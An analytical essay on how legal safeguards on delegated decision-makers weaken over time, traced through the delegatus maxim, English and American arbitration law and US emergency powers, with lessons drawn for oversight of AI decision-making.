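# What happens to safeguards after the law accepts a delegated decision-maker: from arbitration to AI

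## Delegation, safeguards and how a safeguard can weaken

Delegation means letting another person, body or machine (the delegate) make a decision that the law had reserved to someone else. For example, two companies may take a dispute to an arbitrator instead of a judge, or a legislature may leave the detailed rules on food or medicines to an agency. Legislatures and courts rarely accept such an arrangement without conditions. The conditions they attach at the start are the initial safeguards, such as later review by a court, a duty to give reasons, or a fixed date on which the delegate's power expires.

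The U.S. President's emergency powers are subject to one such condition, which has weakened since it was enacted. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 (*Public Law 94-412*) allowed the two Houses of Congress to end a declared emergency by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the President's signature. Since 1985, according to the amendment note on GovInfo, the same section has required a joint resolution "enacted into law", which the President can veto. Congress can still end an emergency, but it now needs either the President's consent or a two-thirds vote in each House to override his veto.

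Lawmakers are now writing similar conditions for decisions by AI systems. The history of the older conditions is some of the best evidence about how long the new ones will last.

### The maxim against sub-delegation

Common lawyers have long repeated the maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, a delegate may not delegate. Strictly, it bars only re-delegation. I may appoint an agent to sell my house, but the agent may not appoint someone else to do it. Duff and Whiteside (1929), in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, quote the reason that the American judge Joseph Story gave in 1839, which is that the principal personally trusted this agent and might never have chosen the other person. Story then allowed exceptions that removed most of the restriction. The agent may pass the job on if the principal expressly allowed it, if the law makes it indispensable, if it is the custom of the trade,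 or if both sides understood that such business is done that way. Duff and Whiteside summarise the rule as saying that an agent cannot re-delegate "unless there is some reason why" he should.

The maxim that delegated power cannot be delegated again is not a firm rule, and its historical basis is also weak. Medieval commentators on Roman and canon law used it to limit judges who held their jurisdiction from someone else. Its standing in English law came largely from the printed text of Bracton, the thirteenth-century treatise, in which a sixteenth-century printer had set *non* where the good manuscripts have *nec*. With *nec*, the passage means that the king keeps his own power when he delegates it.

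In public law the maxim works as a presumption about what a statute means. Willis (1943), in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, still the standard short account for Canadian lawyers, called it "at most a rule of construction". When a statute gives a decision to a named authority, the court has to read in one of two phrases after the name: "personally", or "or any person authorized by it". Judges weigh the legislature's presumed wish for that authority's own judgment against its presumed wish that government carry on in the usual way, and slight indications are enough for them to choose the second phrase. Willis observed that a dying man's choice of trustee suggests a deliberate choice of person more strongly than a statute that names the "Minister of Justice", when everybody knows that an unknown subordinate will decide.

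In 1943 Canada's Supreme Court let the cabinet pass its wartime power to make regulations to a Controller of Chemicals, and most of the judges relied more on the circumstances of the war than on the words of the Act. Convenience did not always justify delegation. An English judge refused to let the General Medical Council leave the discipline of dentists to an executive committee, because too much was at stake for the dentist.

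After 1943 the presumption weakened further, but Canadian courts also developed what Keyes calls a duty to make law, which requires a body to lay down explicit rules before it leaves their application to someone below it. Keyes surveyed the Canadian cases in *From Delegatus to the Duty to Make Law* (1987) and found that judges had turned from protecting the person who delegates to protecting the people whom the decision affects. In 1959, for example, the Supreme Court struck down a Montreal by-law that made certain liquor licenses depend on the approval of the city's director of police. One judge did so because the by-law gave the director no standard for granting or withholding approval. Keyes thought the courts' vigilance was well founded, but worried that judges had no clear measure of how much detail to demand.

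The maxim helped to decide a case about AI in April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec*. A care home had claimed about $1.2 million from the public health service, and an arbitrator had dismissed the claim as out of time. The article and the four decisions he relied on did not exist. Quebec law doesn't let a court correct an arbitrator's errors of law, and the judge rejected the claimants' first argument partly for that reason. But he could still review whether the parties had received the procedure they had agreed to, which included a decision by the arbitrator they had chosen. He inferred from the fictitious authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and stopped checking the result, and he set the award aside.

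The ruling leaves room for research assistants, clerks and help with citations, and the judge added that slight use of AI, or use on a minor point, might not void an award. The Toronto law firm Torkin Manes, in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, reads the ruling as letting an adjudicator hand clerical work to a machine, but not the decision or its reasons. That reading is fair but incomplete, because much of the judge's reasoning starts from what the parties had agreed, and it would presumably apply less strongly if they had knowingly agreed to an AI arbitrator.

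### Why the law accepts delegation anyway

The oldest reason for allowing delegation is the volume of work. An English court once ruled that a food inspector did not have to visit every shop in person to buy his samples, because inspectors had numerous duties and requiring personal visits would limit a very beneficial Act.

Cost is nearly as important, and it can count for or against delegation. In an 1840 case that Keyes recounts, the law sent small and simple claims to a sheriff to spare the parties the cost of a full trial. The sheriff sent one on to an arbitrator. The court set the verdict aside because paying for an arbitrator would defeat the purpose of sending the claim to the sheriff.

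*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) describes administrative agencies as knowing more about their field than the legislature that created them or the courts that review them, and notes that they may also drift from their given purpose. Their expertise makes delegation worthwhile, but it also makes them hard to supervise. Arbitration rests instead on consent. The argument is that people who have agreed to accept an arbitrator's findings have little cause to complain when a court holds them to that agreement.

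People often delegate decisions to save time or money, so a safeguard that uses up those savings will have opponents from the start.

### The kinds of safeguard

Most initial safeguards belong to one of seven kinds:

- Prior approval: an English sanitary authority had to approve before its inspector could start proceedings over a nuisance.
- Later review: a party to a Quebec arbitration has three months to ask a court to set the award aside, on a short list of grounds.
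- Stated reasons: American agencies must give their true reasons for acting, and courts check that they did.
- A responsible human: the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines make judges solely responsible for their decisions and forbid them to delegate the deciding to a computer program.
- Limits on subject matter: family matters and the legal status of persons may not go to arbitration in Quebec.
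- Freedom to refuse: an award does not stand where the agreement to arbitrate was invalid.
- A time limit: a national emergency in the United States lapses after a year by default, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains.

Some safeguards can stop a bad decision, while others can only detect it afterwards. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe this as the difference between control, which operates before or during a system's use and aims to prevent failure, and oversight, which mostly detects failure, repairs it or creates incentives to avoid future failures. They add that oversight meant to prevent harm requires some means of control.

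Views differ on how much a reviewer must understand. Caputo is fairly hopeful, because a court that cannot judge whether an agency's decision was correct can still check that the agency gave reasons and considered the whole record. Manheim and Homewood are less hopeful, because a reviewer who does not understand a system may be unable to recognize its failures. The Quebec case partly supports Caputo. The judge had no power to re-examine the merits, but the defect came to light because somebody looked up the citations, which would have been impossible if the award had carried no reasons. However, competent reasoning with real citations, drafted by the same software, would very likely have passed.

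### Six routes by which a safeguard weakens

Repeal is the most obvious way to weaken a safeguard. The legislature deletes the condition, and anyone can look up the vote, its date and usually a debate.

In reinterpretation, a safeguard's wording stays the same, but courts read it as requiring less. Duff and Whiteside's example is *Field v. Clark*, a tariff case that the United States Supreme Court decided in 1892. The majority and the dissent agreed that Congress could not delegate legislative power to the President. The majority left that principle intact but upheld a law that let him bring tariff provisions into effect, on the theory that he was merely ascertaining an event that Congress had named.

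Severance happens when a court strikes down the safeguard as unconstitutional but leaves the rest of the statute in force. The delegate then keeps the power without the condition on which the legislature granted it. The Supreme Court did this in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), which led Congress to rewrite the emergencies law two years later, according to a column in The Hill.

The person a safeguard protects can waive it by agreement, without any action by a court or legislature. People often do this in a standard contract signed before any dispute exists, when a right to review seems unimportant.

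Nominal review exists on paper but rarely examines or changes a decision, and it is much older than computers. Willis describes English local authorities that were required by statute to "approve" what their committees and officers did. An authority that told a committee to decide alone and report every quarter how many cases it had decided had not approved anything. But if the authority later ratified a particular decision without inquiring into it, the courts counted that as approval. Similarly, in cinema licensing, a county council could not simply require every film to carry the certificate of the British Board of Film Censors, because that gave away the council's power. It could require the certificate if it reserved a right to dispense with it, and nothing in the rule as Willis states it obliged the council ever to use that right. Manheim and Homewood find the modern version in automated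 systems that include a person to check a box, which puts a "veneer of human oversight" on an essentially automatic process. In all these cases, a lawyer may be satisfied that review took place, even though an engineer would not be satisfied that it could have caught an error.

Substitution is a way of avoiding a safeguard without changing it. A delegate who holds two powers, one with more conditions than the other, uses the less restricted one. In *Back to Good*, Weitzman (2021) gives the example of President Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border, which Weitzman regards as a pretext to get money for a wall. Congress's ordinary control over spending remained law throughout.

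Each of these routes requires someone to act, even if only by signing a form. Political scientists also study policy drift, in which a rule's effect changes because circumstances change while the rule stays the same. The idea owes most to Jacob Hacker, Kathleen Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck, and *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) treats it as one of the hidden faces of institutional change. The usual example is a minimum wage fixed in dollars, which loses value to inflation every year that the legislature doesn't raise it.

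Safeguards can drift in the same way. Suppose a statute entitles everyone who is refused a benefit to have an official look at the case again, and ten officials share 16,000 working hours a year for these reviews. With 2,000 refusals a year, they can spend eight hours on each. If software lets the agency process a hundred times as many claims and refusals rise in proportion, they have under five minutes for each. The review has become nominal even though nobody has amended the statute. Drift can also be deliberate, since people who gain from a weakened safeguard can keep it weak just by blocking the amendment that would restore it.

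### The claim under test and its rivals

The pessimistic claim is that acceptance itself erodes safeguards, because once a delegation is ordinary, people forget why the safeguards were there, the delegate finds them a nuisance, and the people they protect are too scattered to defend them. At least three other explanations would account for much the same record.

A safeguard may be dropped because the delegate proved reliable. A condition that made sense for an untried arbitrator or machine may be wasteful after twenty good years, and dropping it then is learning from experience. A safeguard may also have been excessive from the start, like the rule that would have sent the food inspector to every shop. Finally, erosion may look more common than it is because of how cases are chosen. Safeguards that collapse lead to lawsuits, inquiries and angry articles, while one that works for sixty years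 leaves little record, so a writer who looks for erosion will find it. A dozen case histories, however carefully chosen, cannot show how often safeguards erode. They can show how it happens, and a few safeguards that lasted or grew, such as Canada's duty to make law, are enough to refute the claim that it always does.

Reliability is the rival explanation that is hardest to distinguish from erosion, because the most obvious statistic, the overturn rate, can be low in both cases. If reviewers overturn one decision in a thousand, the delegate may be very good or the reviewers may not be looking. Distinguishing the two requires an independent measure of error, such as an audit that decides a sample of cases afresh or a test that plants known mistakes to see whether anyone catches them.

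Four questions therefore matter in any particular case:

1. What exactly was the condition?
2. Who could enforce it?
3. What became of it?
4. Why?

The second deserves more attention than it usually gets. In Quebec, the people entitled to challenge the award had just lost a claim worth over a million dollars, so they had strong reason to check the footnotes. A council receiving a quarterly count of cases had no such reason to look closely. For the fourth, the order of events is often the best clue. If good evidence of the delegate's performance came before the relaxation, reliability is a serious explanation. If the relaxation came first, or nobody collected the evidence, reliability cannot have been the reason, even if the delegate later turned out to be excellent.

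## Arbitration in England: court control of legal questions becomes optional

English courts usually enforced an arbitrator's award, but for more than a century they refused to hold anyone to a promise to arbitrate. In *Kill v Hollister* (1746), an insurance policy provided that any dispute should go to arbitration, but the policyholder went straight to court. The judges let him sue because an agreement between private parties could not "oust" a court, meaning take away its power to hear a case. Lawyers call this the ouster doctrine, and American courts inherited it.

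The early judges gave few reasons for the doctrine. By 1799 the Chief Justice, Lord Kenyon, was following it only because earlier courts had decided the point "again and again", and he declined to say how he would have ruled without them, as Oldham and Kim (2013) record in *Arbitration in America*. Later judges offered explanations. According to Hosking's *The Court's Oversight of Arbitration and Challenging Jurisdiction*, Lord Campbell thought his predecessors had wanted to bring cases into Westminster Hall, where the central courts sat and where judges had once drawn much of their income from fees. Baron Martin reasoned that the law secures to everyone the right to bring a grievance to court, and that an agreement to give up that right for future disputes goes against the law.

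### Arbitration as a step before suing

In *Scott v Avery* (1856), the House of Lords found a way round the doctrine without overruling it. A ship insurance contract made the arbitrators' decision "a condition precedent to the right of any member" to sue, and the Lords upheld the clause. They reasoned that people may define by contract what they owe each other. If an insurer promises to pay only the sum that arbitrators fix, it owes nothing until they have fixed it, and the policyholder has no claim for a court to hear. Once the arbitrators make an award, the courts have full power over the claim.

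One of the judges who advised the Lords called the clause a mere attempt to evade the law. His criticism was reasonable, because a lawsuit brought before arbitration would now fail. Commodity traders still use such clauses widely, according to a 2011 High Court judgment.

### The case stated

Parliament had meanwhile provided a safeguard for questions of law. Meisel (1984), in *The Changing Role of the High Court*, traces it to a defect in an older safeguard. If an award showed a legal mistake on its face, courts could quash it, but their only other option was to uphold it, and arbitrators responded by leaving out their reasons. Some parties therefore asked the arbitrator for two decisions, one based on his own view of the law and another to apply if a court disagreed. The Common Law Procedure Act 1854 gave this practice statutory force. Under the procedure, known as the case stated, the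 arbitrator found the facts and set out the legal question, and a court answered it.

The safeguard was weak at first because the arbitrator didn't have to state a case, and the contract could remove his power to do so. From 1889 a court could order him to submit a legal question during the arbitration, and in 1934 Parliament extended the court's power to the final award. So from 1854 to 1934 the safeguard grew stricter as arbitration became more ordinary, contrary to the pessimistic claim.

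The courts did part of this work themselves. In *Czarnikow v. Roth, Schmidt and Company* (1922), Czarnikow had sold about 20,000 cases of Belgian sugar cubes on the Refined Sugar Association's standard form, and the buyers claimed the right to refuse 7,574 of them. The association's rules sent every dispute, including questions of law, to its own council, and rule 19 forbade either side to ask for a case stated, which would have put a legal question to the court. The buyers asked anyway. The council refused and issued its award two days after the hearing, before the buyers could get to court. The Court of Appeal set the award aside and held that the ban in rule 19 was void.

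Lord Justice Bankes worried about powerful trade associations that encouraged or compelled traders to stay out of court. Lord Justice Atkin feared that each trade would develop its own code of law. Lord Justice Scrutton thought that arbitrators without legal training would probably go wrong on legal points, and he wanted "no Alsatia in England where the King's writ does not run". (Alsatia was a district of London where debtors and criminals once took refuge from arrest.) Meisel points out that the ban came from a standard form and bound the buyers before any dispute arose. That gave the case an element of consumer protection, although both sides traded in sugar.

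### Abolition in 1979

By the 1970s the case stated had become a way to put off paying. A party had to ask for it before seeing the award, which one judge compared to "aiming at a moving object in the dark". Lawyers therefore framed their questions broadly, and the court hearing became almost a new trial of the legal issues. In 1973 the Court of Appeal held that the point of law had to be real, substantial and open to serious argument. Meisel says skilled counsel could easily draft a question that met this test, and arbitrators found it almost impossible to refuse.

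Reformers argued that this destroyed what people mainly wanted from arbitration, a private, quick and final decision by someone who knew the trade. They also argued that London was losing business. Lord Diplock, a senior judge, told the Institute of Arbitrators in 1978 that multinational companies with very large construction and supply contracts were said to be "scouring the world for a convenient arbitral haven". Unlike a sugar trader, such a company could write its own contract and choose another country.

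The evidence of discontent was less clear in the older trades. Christopher Staughton, then a leading barrister, wrote in 1979 that shipping, insurance and commodity firms complained about the old law, sometimes loudly, but that their actions were better evidence than their complaints. Mr Justice Kerr doubted that other systems were always quicker, and cited two arbitrations under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) with delays comparable to the worst in England.

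The House of Commons passed the *Arbitration Act 1979* in a few hours as the Callaghan government came to an end. The Act abolished the case stated and replaced it with an appeal on a question of law. A party could appeal only if all the others consented or the High Court gave leave, and the court could give leave only where the answer might substantially affect a party's rights. Judges lost the power to quash an award for a mistake on its face but could now order an arbitrator to give fuller reasons. The parties could also exclude the appeal by written agreement, which reversed *Czarnikow* for many contracts.

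Parliament kept the old protection where it was most needed. *Excluding Appeals to the Courts in Maritime Arbitration* explains that parties in shipping, commodity and insurance matters could exclude an appeal only after a dispute had arisen. By then, they could judge what the right of appeal was worth. A similar rule covered contracts between British parties.

### Appeals become rare

Two years later, in *Pioneer Shipping Ltd v B.T.P. Tioxide Ltd (Nema)* (1981), the House of Lords narrowed the new appeal by reinterpreting it. The case concerned a ship, the Nema, that was due to load at Sorel in Quebec, where there was a strike. The parties went to an arbitrator because they needed to know quickly whether the ship had to wait there or was free to take other work. He decided for the owners, and the charterers took the case through three levels of court.

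Lord Diplock said that the judge should never have given leave to appeal. The contract's wording was unique, so an appeal would settle nothing for anyone else, and he saw no obvious reason why judges would understand it better than an arbitrator chosen for his knowledge of the trade. Under the guidelines from the case, an appellant with a one-off clause had to show that the arbitrator was obviously wrong. The test for standard clauses was a little easier to meet, because many other traders relied on them. These guidelines were not in the 1979 Act, which had left the decision on leave to the judges' discretion. *The function of the appeals mechanism in arbitration* (Noussia, 2025) finds that judges continued to differ in practice, partly because the guidelines had no statutory force.

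Parliament supplied that force in section 69 of the UK Parliament's *Arbitration Act 1996*. Without the other side's consent, an appellant has to satisfy a judge of four things:

- The answer will substantially affect the rights of at least one party.
- The arbitrators were asked to decide the question.
- On the facts they found, their answer was obviously wrong, or the question is of general public importance and their answer is open to serious doubt.
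- It is just and proper for a court to step in, even though the parties agreed to arbitrate.

The Act also let parties in every trade exclude the appeal in advance, including the three trades that Parliament had protected in 1979. If the Refined Sugar Association adopted a rule against appeals on points of law today, a court would enforce it.

The one remaining protection, section 87 of the 1996 Act, never took effect. It would have let parties to a domestic arbitration, meaning one held in the United Kingdom between parties from there, exclude appeals only after the proceedings had begun. No government brought the section into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2025 as an unused provision. Until then, someone who read only the text of the Act could easily have thought that small British firms had a safeguard against signing away their appeals.

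### How standard rules exclude the appeal

Companies usually name a set of arbitration rules in their contract, and few negotiate a separate clause about appeals. The rules they name may contain a waiver of appeal, as the ICC's do. In 1983 an English judge held in *Arab African v Olieprodukten* that merely referring to the ICC rules excluded an appeal under the 1979 Act, and that the contract itself did not need to mention appeals. Another judge followed him within weeks. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that parties still often exclude section 69 in this way.

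The rules of the London Maritime Arbitrators Association do not exclude appeals, and Noussia found that about 70 percent of section 69 appeals since 1997 concerned maritime disputes. She gives other reasons for this share too, such as the complexity of shipping contracts and the expectations of the trade. But the figure suggests that whether parties appeal depends a good deal on the standard terms. Few contracts restore the right of appeal when those terms remove it.

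### What remains compulsory

Parties can agree to exclude court review of an arbitrator's legal errors, but they cannot exclude review under sections 67 and 68 of the 1996 Act. Section 67 covers arbitrators who had no jurisdiction over the dispute. Section 68 lets a court intervene where a serious irregularity in the proceedings, such as an arbitrator's failure to hear one side fairly, has caused substantial injustice.

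The UK Parliament's *Arbitration Act 2025*, in force since August of that year, did not change section 69. According to Mayer Brown's *Arbitration Act 2025 part 3 what did not change* (2025), users generally thought that the section struck the right balance between finality and correcting blatant errors. Parliament did limit review of jurisdiction. Since 2010 a challenge under section 67 had meant a full rehearing, even if the arbitrators had already heard the same argument. According to the official notes to the 2025 Act, new court rules can now generally stop a party who took part in the arbitration from raising new objections, producing new evidence or having old evidence reheard. Parliament strengthened another safeguard by writing into the statute that arbitrators must disclose anything that might cast reasonable doubt on their impartiality, and that the parties cannot waive this duty.

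*The Commercial Court Report 2024–2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026) records 73 applications under section 69 in the latest year, up from 53. By October 2025, judges had refused permission to appeal in 21 of them and granted it in 18. They had decided only two of the appeals and rejected both. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, estimates that at least 5,000 arbitrations take place in England and Wales each year, so few lead to an appeal.

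There were also 48 applications under section 68. Judges had dismissed 13 and allowed none, and 26 were still pending. Such early counts can mislead. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Challenges and appeals to arbitral awards*, using the figures then available, reported that none of the 37 section 68 challenges from 2023–24 had succeeded. The newer official report lists 39 challenges for that year, of which eight partly succeeded and judges dismissed seven. By contrast, 39 Essex Chambers' *Arbitration Act 1996* puts the success rate for section 67 and 68 challenges at about 5 percent over a number of years. One unusual year doesn't establish a trend, but it suggests that the compulsory review is more than nominal.

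These numbers don't measure how often arbitrators get the law wrong. An award can be wrong without being obviously wrong, and no judge sees an award if the parties have excluded appeals.

### Was it a good change?

For large companies, the case for the change is strong. They have lawyers, they can choose to arbitrate in another country, and many would rather have a final answer than a perfect one. London has also remained a leading place for international arbitration. A 2021 survey, cited in the government's account of the policy behind the 2025 Act, ranked it equal first with Singapore. The ranking shows that London can stay popular while appeals are optional, though it doesn't prove that the reforms were responsible, since London was already popular before 1979.

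Parliament relaxed court control mainly because of delay and competition, and less because of arbitrators' reliability. Lord Diplock did argue that arbitrators were competent to interpret commercial contracts, but he was discussing unusual contracts, two years after the reform, and he relied on reasoning rather than any check of arbitrators' awards.

The argument from consent is weaker for a small firm that accepts a larger company's standard terms. Arbitrators in England also decide rent reviews and family disputes, where the parties may have no legal department. The 1979 rule gave many such parties a simple protection with little disadvantage to others, because parties who wanted a final decision could still agree to one once the dispute had begun.

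Meisel was also concerned about people who never took part in an arbitration. English commercial law had developed largely through regular appeals from arbitrators, and when a court settled the meaning of a standard clause, every trader who relied on it benefited. Two companies that agree to exclude an appeal save time and money, but they have no reason to consider what other traders lose when the legal question stays unsettled.

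## Arbitration in the United States: from merchants' disputes to workers and consumers

Parliament loosened court control of arbitration in England through statutes, so each change has a date and a text, whereas in the United States judges made most of the changes. Congress has hardly altered the main provisions of the Federal Arbitration Act since 1925, but the Act now covers tens of millions of workers and consumers whom its sponsors did not have in mind.

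### What Congress passed in 1925

American courts inherited from England the ouster doctrine, under which either side could withdraw from arbitration at any time before the award. In 1845 Joseph Story, the judge who had explained why an agent may not re-delegate, gave his own reasons for the doctrine. He wrote that arbitrators could not put witnesses on oath or force anyone to produce documents, and that they seldom knew enough law for a complicated case.

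The 1925 Act made a written arbitration clause in a contract involving interstate or foreign commerce "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", except on grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud. If one side sues anyway, the court must pause the lawsuit and can order that side to arbitrate. After the arbitration, the court enforces the award unless someone obtained it by fraud or the arbitrator was biased, refused to hear relevant evidence or exceeded his powers. The Act did not include mistakes of law among these grounds, and it had no equivalent of the English case stated procedure.

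Katherine Stone's *Arbitration—From Sacred Cow to Golden Calf* (2023) traces the Act to New York's commercial lawyers and the trade associations they represented. By 1925 there were 800 to 1,000 national associations, of lumbermen, canners, bankers and others. They wanted respected members of their own trade to settle disputes by its customs. Julius Henry Cohen and Kenneth Dayton, who drafted the Act, wrote in 1926 that "not all questions arising out of contracts ought to be arbitrated". They thought arbitration suited ordinary disputes between merchants over matters such as quantity, quality and time of delivery, and the simpler legal questions these raised.

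Congress wrote only some of these expectations into the Act. Section 1 exempted the employment contracts of seamen, railroad employees and "any other class of workers engaged in foreign or interstate commerce". Section 4 required a court to be satisfied that the parties had agreed to arbitrate before ordering arbitration. But the text did not limit the Act to merchants, to simple questions or to contracts that both sides had negotiated.

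### Who decides whether the agreement is valid

In *Prima Paint v. Flood & Conklin* (1967), a company claimed that the other party to a contract had tricked it into signing by concealing its own insolvency. The Supreme Court held that arbitrators should decide the claim. Section 4 of the Federal Arbitration Act refers to the making of the arbitration agreement, and the majority treated the arbitration clause as a separate agreement inside the larger contract. A judge would therefore decide a claim of fraud about the clause itself and leave claims of fraud about the contract as a whole to the arbitrators.

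One practical argument for this separability rule is that without it, anyone could delay arbitration by alleging fraud. But people rarely lie about the arbitration clause itself, so the rule moved many disputes about validity from judges to arbitrators. In 2006 the Court applied the rule to payday loans that borrowers said were illegal under Florida law. Florida's supreme court had refused to order arbitration under a contract that might be criminal.

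The justices were more cautious in *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995). They held unanimously that arbitrators could decide the extent of their own powers only if there was "clear and unmistakable" evidence that the parties had agreed to this. Justice Breyer called the question "rather arcane" and explained that a person signing a contract might well not think about it.

Companies could meet that test by adding a sentence, called a delegation clause, that gave such questions to the arbitrator. Antonio Jackson had signed an agreement containing one when he took a job at Rent-A-Center. He later sued for race discrimination and argued that the whole arbitration agreement was too unfair to enforce. In *Rent-A-Center v. Jackson* (2010), the Court applied the separability rule a second time, by five votes to four. It treated the delegation clause as a separate agreement inside the arbitration agreement.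 Because Jackson had not challenged that clause specifically, the arbitrator would decide whether the arbitration agreement was fair. The test was designed to protect people who might overlook the arcane question of who decides such disputes, but that protection now depended on their lawyers raising the even more arcane question of whether the delegation clause itself was valid.

Some lower courts still refused to send a case to arbitration if the clause plainly had nothing to do with it. For example, Shirley Douglas opened a checking account in 2002 and closed it within a year. Several years later, her lawyer allegedly embezzled her compensation for a car accident, and she sued a bank where he had kept accounts. That bank had merged with her old one and invoked the arbitration clause from her closed account. A federal appeals court called the bank's argument groundless and let her case proceed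 in court. But in *Henry Schein v. Archer & White* (2019), the Supreme Court unanimously abolished this exception because the justices found no support for it in the Act. If the contract lets the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration, a court must now leave that decision to him, however weak the argument for arbitration is.

### State protections fall away

For decades, most lawyers assumed that the Act bound only federal courts. California's supreme court had read a state law protecting franchise buyers as guaranteeing them a hearing before a judge. *Southland v. Keating* (1984) overrode that guarantee, holding that the Act also bound state courts. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that Congress had used its power over commerce to create a national policy, and that parties should not be able to avoid it by suing in a state court. Justice O'Connor objected that Congress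 in 1925 had thought it was passing a rule of procedure for federal courts.

Because of *Southland*, states lost simple ways to check that people had agreed to arbitrate. Montana, for example, required contracts to announce an arbitration clause in underlined capitals on the first page. The Court struck down this requirement in 1996 because it applied only to arbitration clauses, and the Act put those clauses on the same footing as other contracts.

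As Stone shows, liberal justices in these early decisions favored overriding state law, while several conservatives dissented to defend the states. Justice Brennan, a liberal, announced a "liberal federal policy favoring arbitration agreements" in 1983 and told courts to resolve doubts in favor of arbitration. Litigation was slow and expensive, and reformers of all kinds hoped arbitration would be quicker and cheaper.

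### Protective statutes go to arbitrators

In *Wilko v. Swan* (1953), the Court had kept investors' claims under the Securities Act of 1933 out of arbitration. A customer accused his brokers of fraud under the Act, which forbids investors to waive its protections in advance. The Court held that the right to go to court was one of those protections. Justice Reed pointed out that arbitrators would apply the statute without a judge's instruction on the law and might give no reasons, in which case nobody could examine how they had understood it.

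The Court took a different approach to antitrust law in *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985). Soler, which sold Plymouth cars in Puerto Rico, alleged that Mitsubishi and a Chrysler company had unlawfully divided up the market and stopped it from shipping 966 surplus cars to other American dealers. Its contract with Mitsubishi required disputes to be arbitrated in Japan. Lower courts had long refused to let arbitrators decide antitrust claims, partly because private antitrust lawsuits also protect the public's interest in competition.

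The U.S. Supreme Court voted five to three to order arbitration, reasoning that a party who agrees to arbitrate keeps all its rights under the statute and changes only the forum in which it pursues them. The majority relied on the needs of international trade and declined to decide whether the same would apply to a domestic contract. It also required that the claimant be able to vindicate its statutory rights effectively before the arbitrators, and said it would have "little hesitation" in condemning an agreement that waived those rights in advance.

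Finally, the Court promised that American judges would have a chance to protect the antitrust laws when asked to enforce the award. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *On Arbitrating Antitrust/Competition Disputes* (2018) calls this probably the most discussed part of the opinion. But review of the substance had to "remain minimal". The Court described checking whether the arbitrators had considered the antitrust claims "and actually decided them", so an award might survive even if the arbitrators had badly misunderstood the law.

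The opinion also bears on whether courts relaxed a safeguard because arbitrators had proved reliable. The majority wrote that judicial suspicion of arbitrators was out of date. But it also acknowledged that the potential of international tribunals to resolve such disputes efficiently had "not yet been tested", so the Court relaxed the safeguard before it had evidence of how well they would do.

The limit to international contracts lasted two years. In *Shearson v. McMahon* (1987), the Court sent domestic claims under the racketeering laws and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 to arbitration. It had more reason to trust arbitration this time, because the Securities and Exchange Commission could by then supervise the stock exchanges' arbitration rules. In effect, a regulator's control of the procedure replaced a court's decision. In *Rodriguez de Quijas v. Shearson* (1989), the Court overruled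 *Wilko* by five votes to four, on the ground that the earlier decision rested on an outdated distrust of arbitration.

*Gilmer v. Interstate/Johnson Lane* (1991) extended the same reasoning to employment. Robert Gilmer, a manager at a brokerage firm, lost his job at 62 and sued for age discrimination. He had registered with the New York Stock Exchange, whose rules required arbitration. The Court held that he had to show that Congress meant to keep such claims in court, and that an employer's stronger bargaining position did not by itself invalidate the agreement. According to Stone, thousands of employers then put arbitration clauses in their manuals. Most of these employers had no equivalent of the Commission overseeing the procedure.

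### The exemption for workers shrinks and recovers

*Gilmer* left the section 1 exemption unresolved because the arbitration agreement was in a stock exchange registration, not an employment contract. The Court took up the question in *Circuit City v. Adams* (2001), a discrimination case brought by an electronics salesman. By five votes to four, it read "any other class of workers" to mean only other transportation workers. Courts often read general words that follow specific ones as covering only similar things. The majority reasoned that Congress would hardly have needed to mention seamen and railroad employees if it had meant to exempt every worker.

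That is a reasonable reading of the sentence on its own, but it looks less fair beside the Court's reading of section 2. The Court had interpreted "involving commerce" in that section to reach as far as Congress's modern power over commerce, which is much wider than judges believed in 1925. The Act's coverage had grown with that power, and the dissenters thought the exemption should have grown with it. They also pointed out that the exemption answered a complaint from the seamen's union, whose president feared that workers would lose their access to the courts.

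Since 2019 the Court has read the exemption more broadly, with the same close attention to wording. *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019) held that "contracts of employment" includes the contracts of independent contractors, because people used the phrase that way in 1925. *Southwest Airlines v. Saxon* (2022) exempted a ramp supervisor who loaded cargo but did not travel with it. *Bissonnette v. LePage Bakeries* (2024) held that a transportation worker need not work for a transportation company to be exempt.

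The latest case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Flowers Foods, Inc. v. Brock* (2026). Angelo Brock collected bread and cakes from a Colorado warehouse and delivered them to local stores. The company argued that an exempt worker must either cross a state line or handle a vehicle that does. In response, Justice Gorsuch gave the example of three drivers who carry a load of cakes from one state to another. The first drives it to the border, the second drives it ten feet across, and the third delivers it to the customer. On the company's theory, only the second driver would be engaged in interstate commerce, and the Court unanimously rejected that result.

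The ruling will not help every driver. The Court left open whether it matters that Brock worked through his own company and bought the goods before reselling them. Bloomberg Government's *Justices' Ruling Will Help Gig Workers Take Companies to Court* (2026) predicts that it will help drivers for Amazon Flex, who deliver packages on the last part of a longer journey, more reliably than drivers for DoorDash or Instacart. Even an exempt worker may have to arbitrate under state law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Federal Arbitration Act Exemption for Transportation Workers* (2026) explains, though state law might not enforce a ban on class actions.

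### Parties cannot contract for more review

English companies that say nothing about appeals keep a limited right to appeal on a question of law. Under the American Act, companies cannot get such an appeal even if both want it. In *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and its tenant, the toy company Mattel, had agreed that a court could overturn the award for a legal error. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act lists the only grounds for overturning an award and that parties cannot add to them. It feared that fuller review would turn arbitration into a first step toward a lawsuit, but it left open whether parties could get more review under state law.

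The decision also weakened a protection that judges had developed from a remark in *Wilko*. Some federal courts had set aside awards made in "manifest disregard" of the law, where an arbitrator knew the legal rule and ignored it. Stone reports that appeals courts now disagree about whether this ground survives. Some treat manifest disregard as one way an arbitrator can exceed their powers, while others have abandoned the ground.

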